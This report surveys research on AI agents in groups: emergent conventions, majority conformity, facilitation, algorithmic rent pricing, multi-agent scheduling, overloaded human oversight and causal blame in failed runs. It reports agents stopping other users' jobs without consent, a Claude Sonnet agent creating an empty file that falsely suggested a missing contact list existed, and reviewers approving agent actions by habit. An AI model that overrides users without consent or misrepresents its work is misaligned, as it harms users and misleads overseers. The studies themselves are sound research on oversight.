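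The same benchmark suggests that some apparent conventions can arise without negotiation. Six models reached agreement as early as the test could detect it. In the records kept for five of them, the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list.

### Group size and following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; also published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents no points and no memory. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' current opinions and chose again, with no instruction to agree. In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always ended up unanimous, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

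The researchers describe the tendency to follow the majority with one formula. Let m be the average opinion in the group, running from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to +1 (everyone holds the first). The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and β is what they call the majority force. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss. Suppose 60 per cent of the group holds the first opinion, so that m = 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses that opinion about 69 per cent of the time, and the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the figure is 55 per cent, and the majority tends to shrink back towards an even split. The dividing line is β = 1, and full agreement in a large group requires a somewhat stronger force.

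For most models β fell as the group grew, and beyond a certain size agreement became very unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest size tested. De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. The comparison is loose, because maintaining relationships with 200 people is very different from choosing between two letters. De Marzo told ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, that the results show "a basic ingredient", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

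The limit may also depend on how the agents receive the information. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that it comes from turning a long list of opinions into a count, not from how opinions spread. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks, so the cause is in dispute. If counting is the obstacle, agents might agree in much larger groups on the many websites that show a running total of votes or likes.

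*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up in which De Marzo's team gave agents 100 pairs of opposing positions on topics such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 agents often settled on a position that the model tends to reject when asked alone. A few agents programmed to hold such a position could get the rest to adopt it, and the group kept that position after the researchers removed those agents.

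### From a naming game to a committee or a forum

Agent-only results are a poor guide to how people would behave. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports an experiment that gave each agent the answer one human had held before a group discussion, then had the agents discuss the task. Full consensus was reached by 24 per cent of the human groups and by a far larger share of the agent groups. One difference was that about a fifth of the humans lurked, while almost none of the agents did.

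Even Chen's mixed groups differ from a committee, because their members earned money only by matching and had no stake in whether the figure was a rabbit. When people benefit from choosing differently, they can move away from agents' choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 20 choose repeatedly between two roads, each of which became slower as more players used it. A daily message named the less crowded road and warned that many drivers might switch to it. The agents, all running one GPT model, almost never took that road.

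Ezaki and colleagues tested groups of 20 players that included five, ten or 15 AI agents, with eight groups of each kind. In the groups with 15 agents, the humans took the recommended road 91 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time in all-human groups. The humans' journeys averaged 44 minutes, against 80 for the agents. On a scale where 0.5 means that everyone takes one road, imbalance between the roads ranged from 0.24 to 0.29 in the groups with 15 agents and from 0.06 to 0.11 in those with five or ten. The humans adapted without knowing how many agents there were. On average they guessed that between 63 and 69 per cent of players were AI, whether the true figure was 25, 50 or 75.

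A committee has elements of both games. Members gain from using the same terms, because a proposal is hard to discuss when everyone calls it something different. They may also gain from opposing a proposal that harms them. Agents could therefore change a committee's vocabulary more easily than its votes, although new vocabulary might affect later votes. None of the experiments described here tested this with a real committee. A human chair could also stop the drift in vocabulary by insisting on the old term, but Chen's groups had no chair.

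Forums differ from Chen's game in who meets whom and how much each member writes. In the game, everyone met at random and wrote one sentence a round, so agents that made up a third of the members also wrote a third of the text. On a forum, a handful of agents can write most of the posts, and the site's ranking determines which posts people see. The agents' influence there probably depends on their share of what people read, which can be far larger or smaller than their share of accounts. Forums also contain clusters of people who mostly talk to each other, and each cluster might keep its own terms. Chen and colleagues note that random mixing is the only arrangement shown to produce group-wide agreement within the time an experiment allows.

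### A few agents that help people agree

The group with three agents reached the highest consensus score in Chen's study, and its descriptions still mentioned rabbits. This was only one group, and its lead over the all-human group was small, but other research also finds that agents can help people coordinate. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports experiments in which 1,024 people played a cooperation game in 64 networks. When simple bots stepped in as people were choosing partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent. The bots changed who played with whom and did not need to persuade anyone.

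The best share of agents in a group depends on the aim. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) found with a mathematical model that an intermediate share best promotes cooperation. In Chen's game, however, consensus was lowest at intermediate shares. The results are compatible because cooperating at a personal cost is a different problem from settling on the same words.

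An agent can also help a group by facilitating its discussion, without a vote or an opinion of its own. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool them. In some groups a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members or argued for an alternative when agreement came quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings and could not supply the answer.

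Without a facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent). With a model as facilitator, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent) when it wrote to the whole group, and in the same number when it wrote to each member privately. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average against 1.7. Part of the gain may reflect greater agreement rather than better judgement, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and facilitated groups were more often unanimous.

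The gains are less clear on questions of value. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements and revises them after criticism, outperformed human mediators at finding common ground and left groups less divided. But in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues found that LLM facilitators did not significantly increase consensus among 879 people who discussed in groups of three how to split real donations between charities. The discussions lasted at most five minutes, which may have been too short for a facilitator to make much difference.

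The facilitators shifted allocations by up to 5.5 percentage points for some charities. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive, although measures of who spoke did not improve. They also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitator had shifted the allocations.

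## Decisions that agents prepare or carry out for people

An agent can influence a decision without arguing for anything or joining a discussion. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a flat. The agent filters her options by dropping every flat without a floor plan, and it sets a default by booking viewings for Saturday unless she objects. It may negotiate the rent with a letting agency's software and then send her a completed application that needs only her signature.

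The effects of these agents depend heavily on who controls them. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect agents to mediate how people navigate and act online. They warn that agents controlled by the dominant search and commerce companies would deepen surveillance and lock-in, and they argue for agents that users control. Even agents that serve their users faithfully can produce bad results when the users' decisions affect one another, or when one person has too many agents to supervise.

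### One pricing system for competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. Its products are pricing programs, not language-model agents, but they show what can happen when one system prepares the same decision for many competitors.

Renters who sued allege that landlords gave RealPage private figures on rents and occupancy and then used its recommendations to raise rents, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* RealPage also gathered such information through market surveys, ProPublica reported. RealPage's software included features that limited rent decreases, and the company hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The software could also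 accept the recommended rents automatically, so they could take effect without anyone at the landlord's office considering them.

Landlords who share an adviser might charge more. In a hypothetical case, a landlord has 100 flats at $2,000 a month, and ten are empty, so she takes in $180,000. If she cuts the rent to $1,900 and draws ten tenants from neighbouring buildings, she takes in $190,000. But if her neighbours match the cut, nobody moves, and she takes in $171,000. The landlords do better as a group if they all hold their rents, but each gains by being the only one to cut. Tenants benefit from that incentive, and software that discourages every landlord in the area from cutting weakens it, even if the landlords never speak to one another.

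The available estimate is that the software led to overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market. If those percentages apply to the rent paid, a tenant whose monthly rent was $2,000 was overcharged by $40 to $260 a month. The estimate comes from the plan for dividing settlement money among renters and is not a court finding. Any such figure also depends on a guess about what rents would have been without the software, and rents rise for other reasons, such as a housing shortage.

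RealPage settled with the US Department of Justice in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, according to The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic data in real-time pricing, restrict some of its AI training data to information at least a year old, and turn off automatic acceptance unless a user opts in, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. The department also required a court-appointed monitor. The terms last seven years, or as few as four if the department considers further oversight unnecessary, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

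Separately, 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing, agreed to pay renters $359.9 million. A federal court in Tennessee gave final approval in October 2026. The renters' claims against RealPage continue, and so does North Carolina's case, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The state's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage's software to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

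The software allegedly gave landlords private recommendations based on rivals' confidential figures, limited rent decreases and could apply its own advice. This goes beyond pooling information and leaves much less for each landlord to decide independently. A public index of last year's rents, by contrast, would pool information that tenants could use too. The difference weakens the defence that landlords have always read their competitors' adverts, that better information can show a landlord her rent is too high, and that she remains free to ignore a recommendation.

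The settlements came before a trial could test that defence. The government told the court that the federal settlement fully resolves the problem, despite criticism from a group that favours stricter enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, advised landlords that they could continue "mostly with business as usual". The restrictions on data also leave one source of coordination in place. Landlords who use the same program with only public data may still get similar recommendations, because the program applies the same method to every building.

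### One agent for each person

If each person has a separate agent, people no longer share an adviser, but the agents may interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. It compared a single agent, the coordinator, serving all the users with separate agents for each user that could message one another, and with separate agents that could not.

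The researchers built four simulated settings. In the first, between four and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs on a shared overnight budget for AI usage. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed almost three times the budget. In the second, four programmers each wanted a repair merged into shared software before a deadline, but there wasn't enough testing capacity for all four repairs. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine appointments to fit them in. In the fourth, groups of friends or colleagues shared a food order or a travel booking, and one person had a particular request, such as paying more than an even share.

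The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three settings.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software repairs | Value of merged repairs, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

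In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. Without messages, separate agents achieved only 7 per cent of the possible value in the budget setting and rarely honoured the request in the group bookings. In the clinic, however, Opus 5's agents did better without messages, perhaps because they could still read shared notes on each patient.

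The causes differed between settings. In the budget setting, nobody was responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most, and many agents did nothing. In teams of four running GPT-5.6-sol, 82 per cent of agents acted at some point, compared with 25 per cent in teams of 16. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so the best result for the group sometimes meant a worse result for a user who had not agreed to it.

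When patients' details arrived over several calls, Opus 5's agents at the clinic failed to book some patients in time. In 80 per cent of these failures, a single agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was often not the main problem. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

In the group bookings, agents often completed orders before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order was sent the request at least 94 per cent of the time, but had seen it before ordering only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. The group's order honoured the request in 56 to 68 per cent of cases when the agent had seen it, and in 19 to 36 per cent when it had not.

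Simple rules closed much of the gap between separate agents and the coordinator. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46 per cent for trying again. With firmer booking instructions, Opus 5's clinic agents reached 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. In the budget setting, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator once they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. Separate agents therefore need not do worse than a coordinator, but someone has to set the rules, and strangers whose agents meet on a booking site may have no one to do it.

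The comparison also favours the coordinator because it received every user's request and, in the first two settings, the researchers scored it on total value. A user whose job came last might reasonably prefer an agent that argued for her. Buyers and sellers could hardly share a coordinator, since each would want it to serve their own side.

### Markets where agents trade with agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents represented competing businesses. With ideal search results, the leading models of the time came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. In such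 a market, a customer would see a sensible restaurant booking and never learn that a better offer arrived a few seconds later. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows how an agent can narrow a choice to one option before its user sees anything.

Agents that serve different people can also crowd together because they respond to information in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that chose between services, where at most eight requests could succeed. If each agent had chosen at random, with the best common probability, the group would have completed 7.4 requests on average. The researchers gave all nine agents the same random number in some groups and gave each agent a different number in others. The groups with different numbers wasted less capacity, although the overall rate of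 choosing each service was almost the same. Similarly, in Ezaki's road experiment, agents running one model almost all avoided the same road. People whose assistants share a model could therefore miss an empty appointment slot because every assistant predicted that the others would take it.

### One person checking many agents

When agents produce work faster than people can check it, oversight saturates. Reid and colleagues include this among the failures of multi-agent systems. For example, suppose a company has 200 agents, and each takes 30 actions a day that someone should check. At two minutes a check, the company needs 200 hours of review a day, or 25 reviewers working eight hours each. One reviewer could check only 240 of the 6,000 actions, or 4 per cent, and would have 4.8 seconds for each action if they tried to check them all.

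Checking a random sample can easily miss rare harmful actions. If ten of the 6,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer who checks 4 per cent at random will miss all ten about two days in three. Two minutes may also be too short to check an action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code which still passed the automatic checks. Participants caught only 28 of 71 faults. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. In 79 per cent of the misses with a confidence rating, they were highly confident that their work met the requirements. Each participant was supervising only one agent, with no others waiting for review.

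Many organisations nevertheless depend on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. But 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, which keeps the amount of checking manageable. Longer runs or more agents would give people more to check.

People under this load approve most requests. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command in each session. Testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or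 more requests.

The decline fits the idea that repeated requests wear down attention. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also suggests that it does. The paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

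Reviewing agents' code carefully does not seem to be enough to prevent people from approving agents' actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some kinds of agent action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve without a close look, at 70 per cent compared with 43. This does not mean that knowing about the risks makes people careless, because frequent users may both hear of more incidents and see more requests. However, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.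 All these figures are self-reported.

A person working with a team of agents may also miss most of the errors that individual agents make. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one person worked with a lead agent and several subordinate agents. Across three experiments, the person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the subordinates' errors. The lead agent caught many errors, and the person was still useful for checking whether results made physical sense. A person may therefore contribute more by checking whether the work makes sense than by trying to catch every error.

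Some evidence suggests that experienced users supervise agents differently rather than giving up on supervision. The Decoder reported that new users of Anthropic's coding agent approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may be letting routine steps pass and watching for problems. However, Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with closer approval or more safeguards.

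A company could also use software to select the few actions that need human review. If only 240 of the 6,000 actions could do serious harm, and the software found all of them, one reviewer would be enough. But the software would then determine which actions a person reviewed, and nobody would see any harmful ones it missed.

### When the decision is still the person's own

Suppose a man asks his agent to find a hotel room near the station for less than $150. In every version of this case he ends up in the same hotel at the same price, and he can always cancel the booking. Only the number of hotels the agent shows him changes.

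If the agent books a hotel without showing him any, he has decided to delegate and has set two conditions, but the agent has chosen the hotel. If it shows him one, he also decides whether that hotel is acceptable, but he cannot tell whether it is the best available. If it shows him three, he can compare them and choose. If it shows him 200, the whole choice is formally his, but he will probably read only the first ten, so the order of the list largely determines which hotels he considers.

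Showing more hotels therefore gives him more say in the decision, up to the number he can reasonably compare. But his say also depends on which hotels the agent shows. If two of the three are an hour from the station, he will pick the third, just as if the agent had shown only that one. A single hotel that meets his conditions may also reflect his wishes better than a list of 200 ranked by a booking company.

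A better test is whether the person would have chosen differently after seeing what the agent left out, and whether they could easily have found out what was missing. By this test, someone whose agent drops flats without floor plans has lost part of her decision if she would have wanted one of those flats and never learns about the rule. The test is hard to apply when people discover what they want by browsing, because nobody can say what they would have chosen. It also has to allow for ordinary delegation, since human travel agents leave out most hotels and their clients still make their own decisions. But a client can ask a travel agent why a hotel is missing, and one travel agent's habits affect only her own clients. A filter in a popular assistant affects everyone who uses it, much as RealPage's recommendations affected many landlords.

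Approving a finished proposal raises the same problem, because someone can click to agree without considering it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, offers a more demanding standard. The Social Science Research Council lists its four components as adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it and timely intervention when it fails. A reviewer with 4.8 seconds per action can stop the agent but has too little time to judge whether to do so.

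People's sense of control over an agent is a poor guide to how much control they have. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Others first wrote rules telling the agent to allow, ask about or never take certain kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, and then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. The 67 per cent excludes actions that their rules had already allowed or blocked, so it is not strictly comparable with the 40 per cent, but the group with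 rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall. Participants reported a high sense of control in every version of the study.

Approvals given by habit can also shape later decisions, because an agent that treats them as a record of what its user wants will learn to do more of what the user never examined. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, and to let users reject an entire approach as well as a single action. Anthropic's data give some support to asking people about the overall approach. Users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also easier to compare with what a person set out to do.

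## Tracing a collective effect to its causes

People who suspect that a group of agents changed a decision need to ask whether the agents did change it, how much each agent contributed, and whether the agents coordinated or just behaved alike. These questions are separate. Cyabra, for example, found signs of coordination among accounts in the US midterms but had no evidence that they changed any votes. Causal attribution, which means establishing which agents or operators caused an outcome and how much each contributed, can be difficult even when nobody disputes the facts.

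### One vote and three agents

Suppose a town is about to vote against a bus lane. The vote will flip if at least two of three AI agents push for the lane on the local forum. All three do, and the town approves the lane.

The three agents together changed the decision, because the lane would have lost without them. Each agent's contribution is harder to determine. The but-for test, which lawyers often use, counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. No single agent was a cause by this test, because if any one had stayed silent, the other two would still have flipped the vote.

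The NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s, handles such cases better. It counts a condition as a cause if some set of actual conditions was enough to produce the outcome with it but not without it. Agents 1 and 2 together were enough to flip the vote, but agent 2 alone was not, so agent 1 was a cause. The same reasoning makes agents 2 and 3 causes, but it does not show how much each agent contributed.

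Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divide an outcome into shares. Imagine that the agents join the campaign one at a time, and that the agent whose arrival flips the vote gets all the credit. In this town that is always the agent who arrives second. Three agents can arrive in six different orders, and each agent comes second in two of them, so each gets a share of one third. The general formula for agent i in a group of n is

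φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of other agents, and s is the number of agents in S. The value v(S) is 1 if those agents would have flipped the vote by themselves, and 0 if not. For agent 1, only the sets {2} and {3} add to the sum. Each adds one sixth, for a total of one third, as before.

Now suppose operator A runs agents 1 and 2, and operator B runs agent 3. Treating each operator as a single unit changes the results of all three tests.

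| Test | Counted by agent | Counted by operator |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | No agent is a cause | A is a cause, B is not |
| NESS | Every agent is a cause | A is a cause, B is not |
| Shapley value | One third each | A gets everything, B gets nothing |

Operator A's two agents could flip the vote on their own, and operator B's single agent could not. B therefore adds nothing, whichever operator joins first. But if credit or blame is divided among agents rather than operators, B's agent still gets a third.

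Both calculations are correct, so the choice between them depends on which unit could have acted differently while everything else stayed the same. If A gave both agents one instruction, it makes little sense to imagine one posting without the other, so the operator is the better unit. If A only hosted the agents for two customers who gave separate instructions, the customers may be the better units. If all three agents favoured the lane because of how a developer trained their shared model, the developer could have changed all three at once.

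Counting by agent also lets an operator change the shares by adding accounts. If A ran three agents instead of two, B's share would fall from a third to a quarter, although B had done nothing differently. Counting by operator avoids this, but it gives B no share even though B's agent did exactly what each of A's agents did. Whether B should be held responsible for what its agent did is a legal and moral question that a causal calculation cannot settle.

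The calculations also require knowing what every possible set of agents would have done. Three agents form eight possible sets, including the empty one, and twenty agents form more than a million. In a real town, people observe the result for only one set.

None of these tests shows whether the agents acted together, because the shares would be the same whether the operators had planned the campaign jointly or did not know of one another. Detecting coordination requires a different test, such as checking whether agent 2 would still have pushed for the lane if agent 1 had received other instructions.

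### Why experiments need many groups

An experiment can show whether agents change decisions by comparing cases with and without them. The usual method randomly assigns individuals to one group or the other, but this can fail when people influence one another. Suppose half the town's residents see the agents' posts and become 10 points more favourable to the lane. They then talk to the other half, who become 6 points more favourable without seeing any posts. Comparing the two halves shows an effect of 4 points, although average support across the town rose by 8. If the other half also became 10 points more favourable, the comparison would show no effect.

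Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole groups, such as giving agents to some towns and not others. Each town then counts as one observation, however many people live there. Extra members add little information when their outcomes are correlated. Under the formula for the effective number of sources, 24 group members whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent people, and at a correlation of 1 they provide as much as one.

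The tangram experiment by Chen and colleagues had only one group at each share of agents, so its published test overstates the certainty of its results. In that test, the drop in consensus from the all-human group to the group with one-third agents was more than 12 standard errors.

A group-level test would calculate how often a gap this large would arise if the agents made no difference and the labels were assigned to groups at random. With one group in each condition, there are two ways to assign the labels, and both give a gap of the same size. With three groups in each condition there are 20 ways, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance 10 per cent of the time. With four there are 70 ways, and the figure is about 3 per cent, below the conventional threshold of 5 per cent. Four groups in each condition would have required 160 people for this one comparison, more than Chen's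 team recruited for the whole experiment. The road-choice experiment by Ezaki and colleagues had eight groups of each kind, so it is much stronger in this respect.

The effects of agents on real votes are even harder to trace. People in neighbouring towns read the same news, so agents active in one town can affect another, and few people would accept researchers secretly assigning AI campaigners to towns at random. A town also cannot hold the same vote again without the agents.

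### Finding the faulty agent in a failed run

A team of software agents should be easier to study, because researchers can read its logs and sometimes rerun it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could use such logs to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches and other tools.

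The benchmark defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, which is a form of the but-for test. The definition assumes that the later steps go right once the mistake is corrected, and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as decisive. In the bus-lane example, correcting the first agent to post and every agent after it would have saved the original vote, so the first agent would get all the blame.

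Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems. They blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, the checker is at fault, because the team could still have recovered until then. By this rule, the second agent to post about the bus lane would be at fault, because its post settled the vote.

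The choice of rule can change which agent is blamed. Reid and colleagues describe four agents working together to organise an event in 2025. OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Instead of reporting that there was no list, Sonnet created an empty file with a name suggesting that it was an export of the list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and all four spent four days searching for the contacts. The earliest-error rule assigns the blame to o3, while the other rule assigns it to Sonnet if Sonnet was responsible for checking the list.

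People find these judgements difficult too. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours annotating the Who&When failures, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations. In TraceElephant, the annotators' first independent judgements had an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Automated methods have improved considerably since 2025, especially at finding the step, but they are still often wrong. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method matched the annotators on the agent or the exact step.

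| Failures | Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all systems | Best results by Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | Influence graph with Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 71.2 | 55.2 |
| Who&When, one hand-built team | Influence graph with Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 63.8 | 29.3 |
| TraceElephant | Reading the full record, 2026 | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| TraceElephant | Reading the full record and rerunning the system, 2026 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

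The rows are only roughly comparable because the TraceElephant methods had access to the correct answer to the task, while the influence-graph method did not. The 2025 figures average results with and without that answer.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) introduces the influence-graph method. A model first turns the log into a diagram of which agent used which earlier output, then works backwards from the failure and checks each link against the original log. Opus 5 found the exact step that caused the failure 46.4 per cent of the time with the raw log alone, so most of the method's score comes from the model, with the diagram adding a smaller part.

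Accuracy scores depend heavily on the length of the run. The automatically assembled teams took at most ten steps, while the hand-built team took up to 130. On the short runs, the influence-graph method came within three steps of the faulty one 84 per cent of the time, but a margin of three steps either way can cover most of a ten-step run. In the 2025 tests, accuracy in identifying the exact step fell almost to zero on the longest runs.

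A random guess would find the faulty step in about 19 per cent of the short runs, while GPT-4o found it in about 13 per cent in 2025 when it read the whole log at once. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends subtracting from a method's score whatever it could have achieved using only the position of a step. For instance, if mistakes usually occur early, a program that always names an early step will do well without reading the log.

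The benchmarks may also make the problem look easier than it is outside the laboratory, because they mostly cover failures with one clear cause. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failures produced by inserting an error into a successful run. It includes only errors that turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the labels reliable, but it also means that every case passes the but-for test, so the benchmark cannot include a failure with more causes than it needed, like the bus-lane vote. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses the multi-agent part of this benchmark because methods already get nearly all the single-agent cases right.

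Methods that are unreliable on single failures can still reveal patterns across many. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results for the hand-built team, all three of their methods identified the agent that caused the most failures. These totals would help an engineer decide which agent to repair first, but they would be poor evidence that an agent caused any particular failure.

### Records split across agents

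Much of the difficulty comes from incomplete records. Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received, such as their instructions and the messages passed to them. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause from such logs in at least 21 per cent of Who&When cases. In their own tests, removing the agents' inputs and the system description reduced accuracy from 66 to 54 per cent in identifying the responsible agent and from 30 to 17 per cent in identifying the responsible step.

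Reid and colleagues trace the problem to information scattered across the agents' separate contexts, the text each agent works from. In the case of the invented contact list, the false belief spread through a shared file, without any agent having to tell the others that the list was real. A log of messages alone would not show this. The log of an agent that joined the search later would show only that it found a file and looked for the contacts, which seems reasonable. Someone could see the mistake by combining the logs with a record of who created the file and on what evidence.

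Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways in which attribution can fail. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help in the first two cases. In the third, Reid and colleagues conclude that people can attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a set. A Shapley calculation could still divide the harm among the agents, but it requires information about what smaller sets of agents would have done, which a log of actual events does not contain.

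Their remedies are to log each agent's actions, intermediate outputs, context and exchanges with other agents, and to give every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier. If five copies share an account, the log may show that the account deleted a file without showing which copy did it. The identifier should also be linked to a named owner, because an organisation can find the agent at fault without knowing on whose behalf it acted.

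One organisation can impose these rules on all its own agents. When the agents belong to several organisations, the whole exchange may be visible to nobody, even if each organisation keeps a complete log of its own side. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a way to build traces of each agent's contribution into the text as the agents generate it, so that an investigator can recover them without the logs.

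### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how hard it is to tell what caused a group's behavior when outsiders see only the results. It resembles Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post. Most of them run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals and gives it a checklist of tasks. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how the agents' owners write files that set their beliefs, personality and posting habits. Within days, agents had founded a religion about crustaceans and posted manifestos against humanity. Some commentators took this as a sign of emerging machine intelligence.

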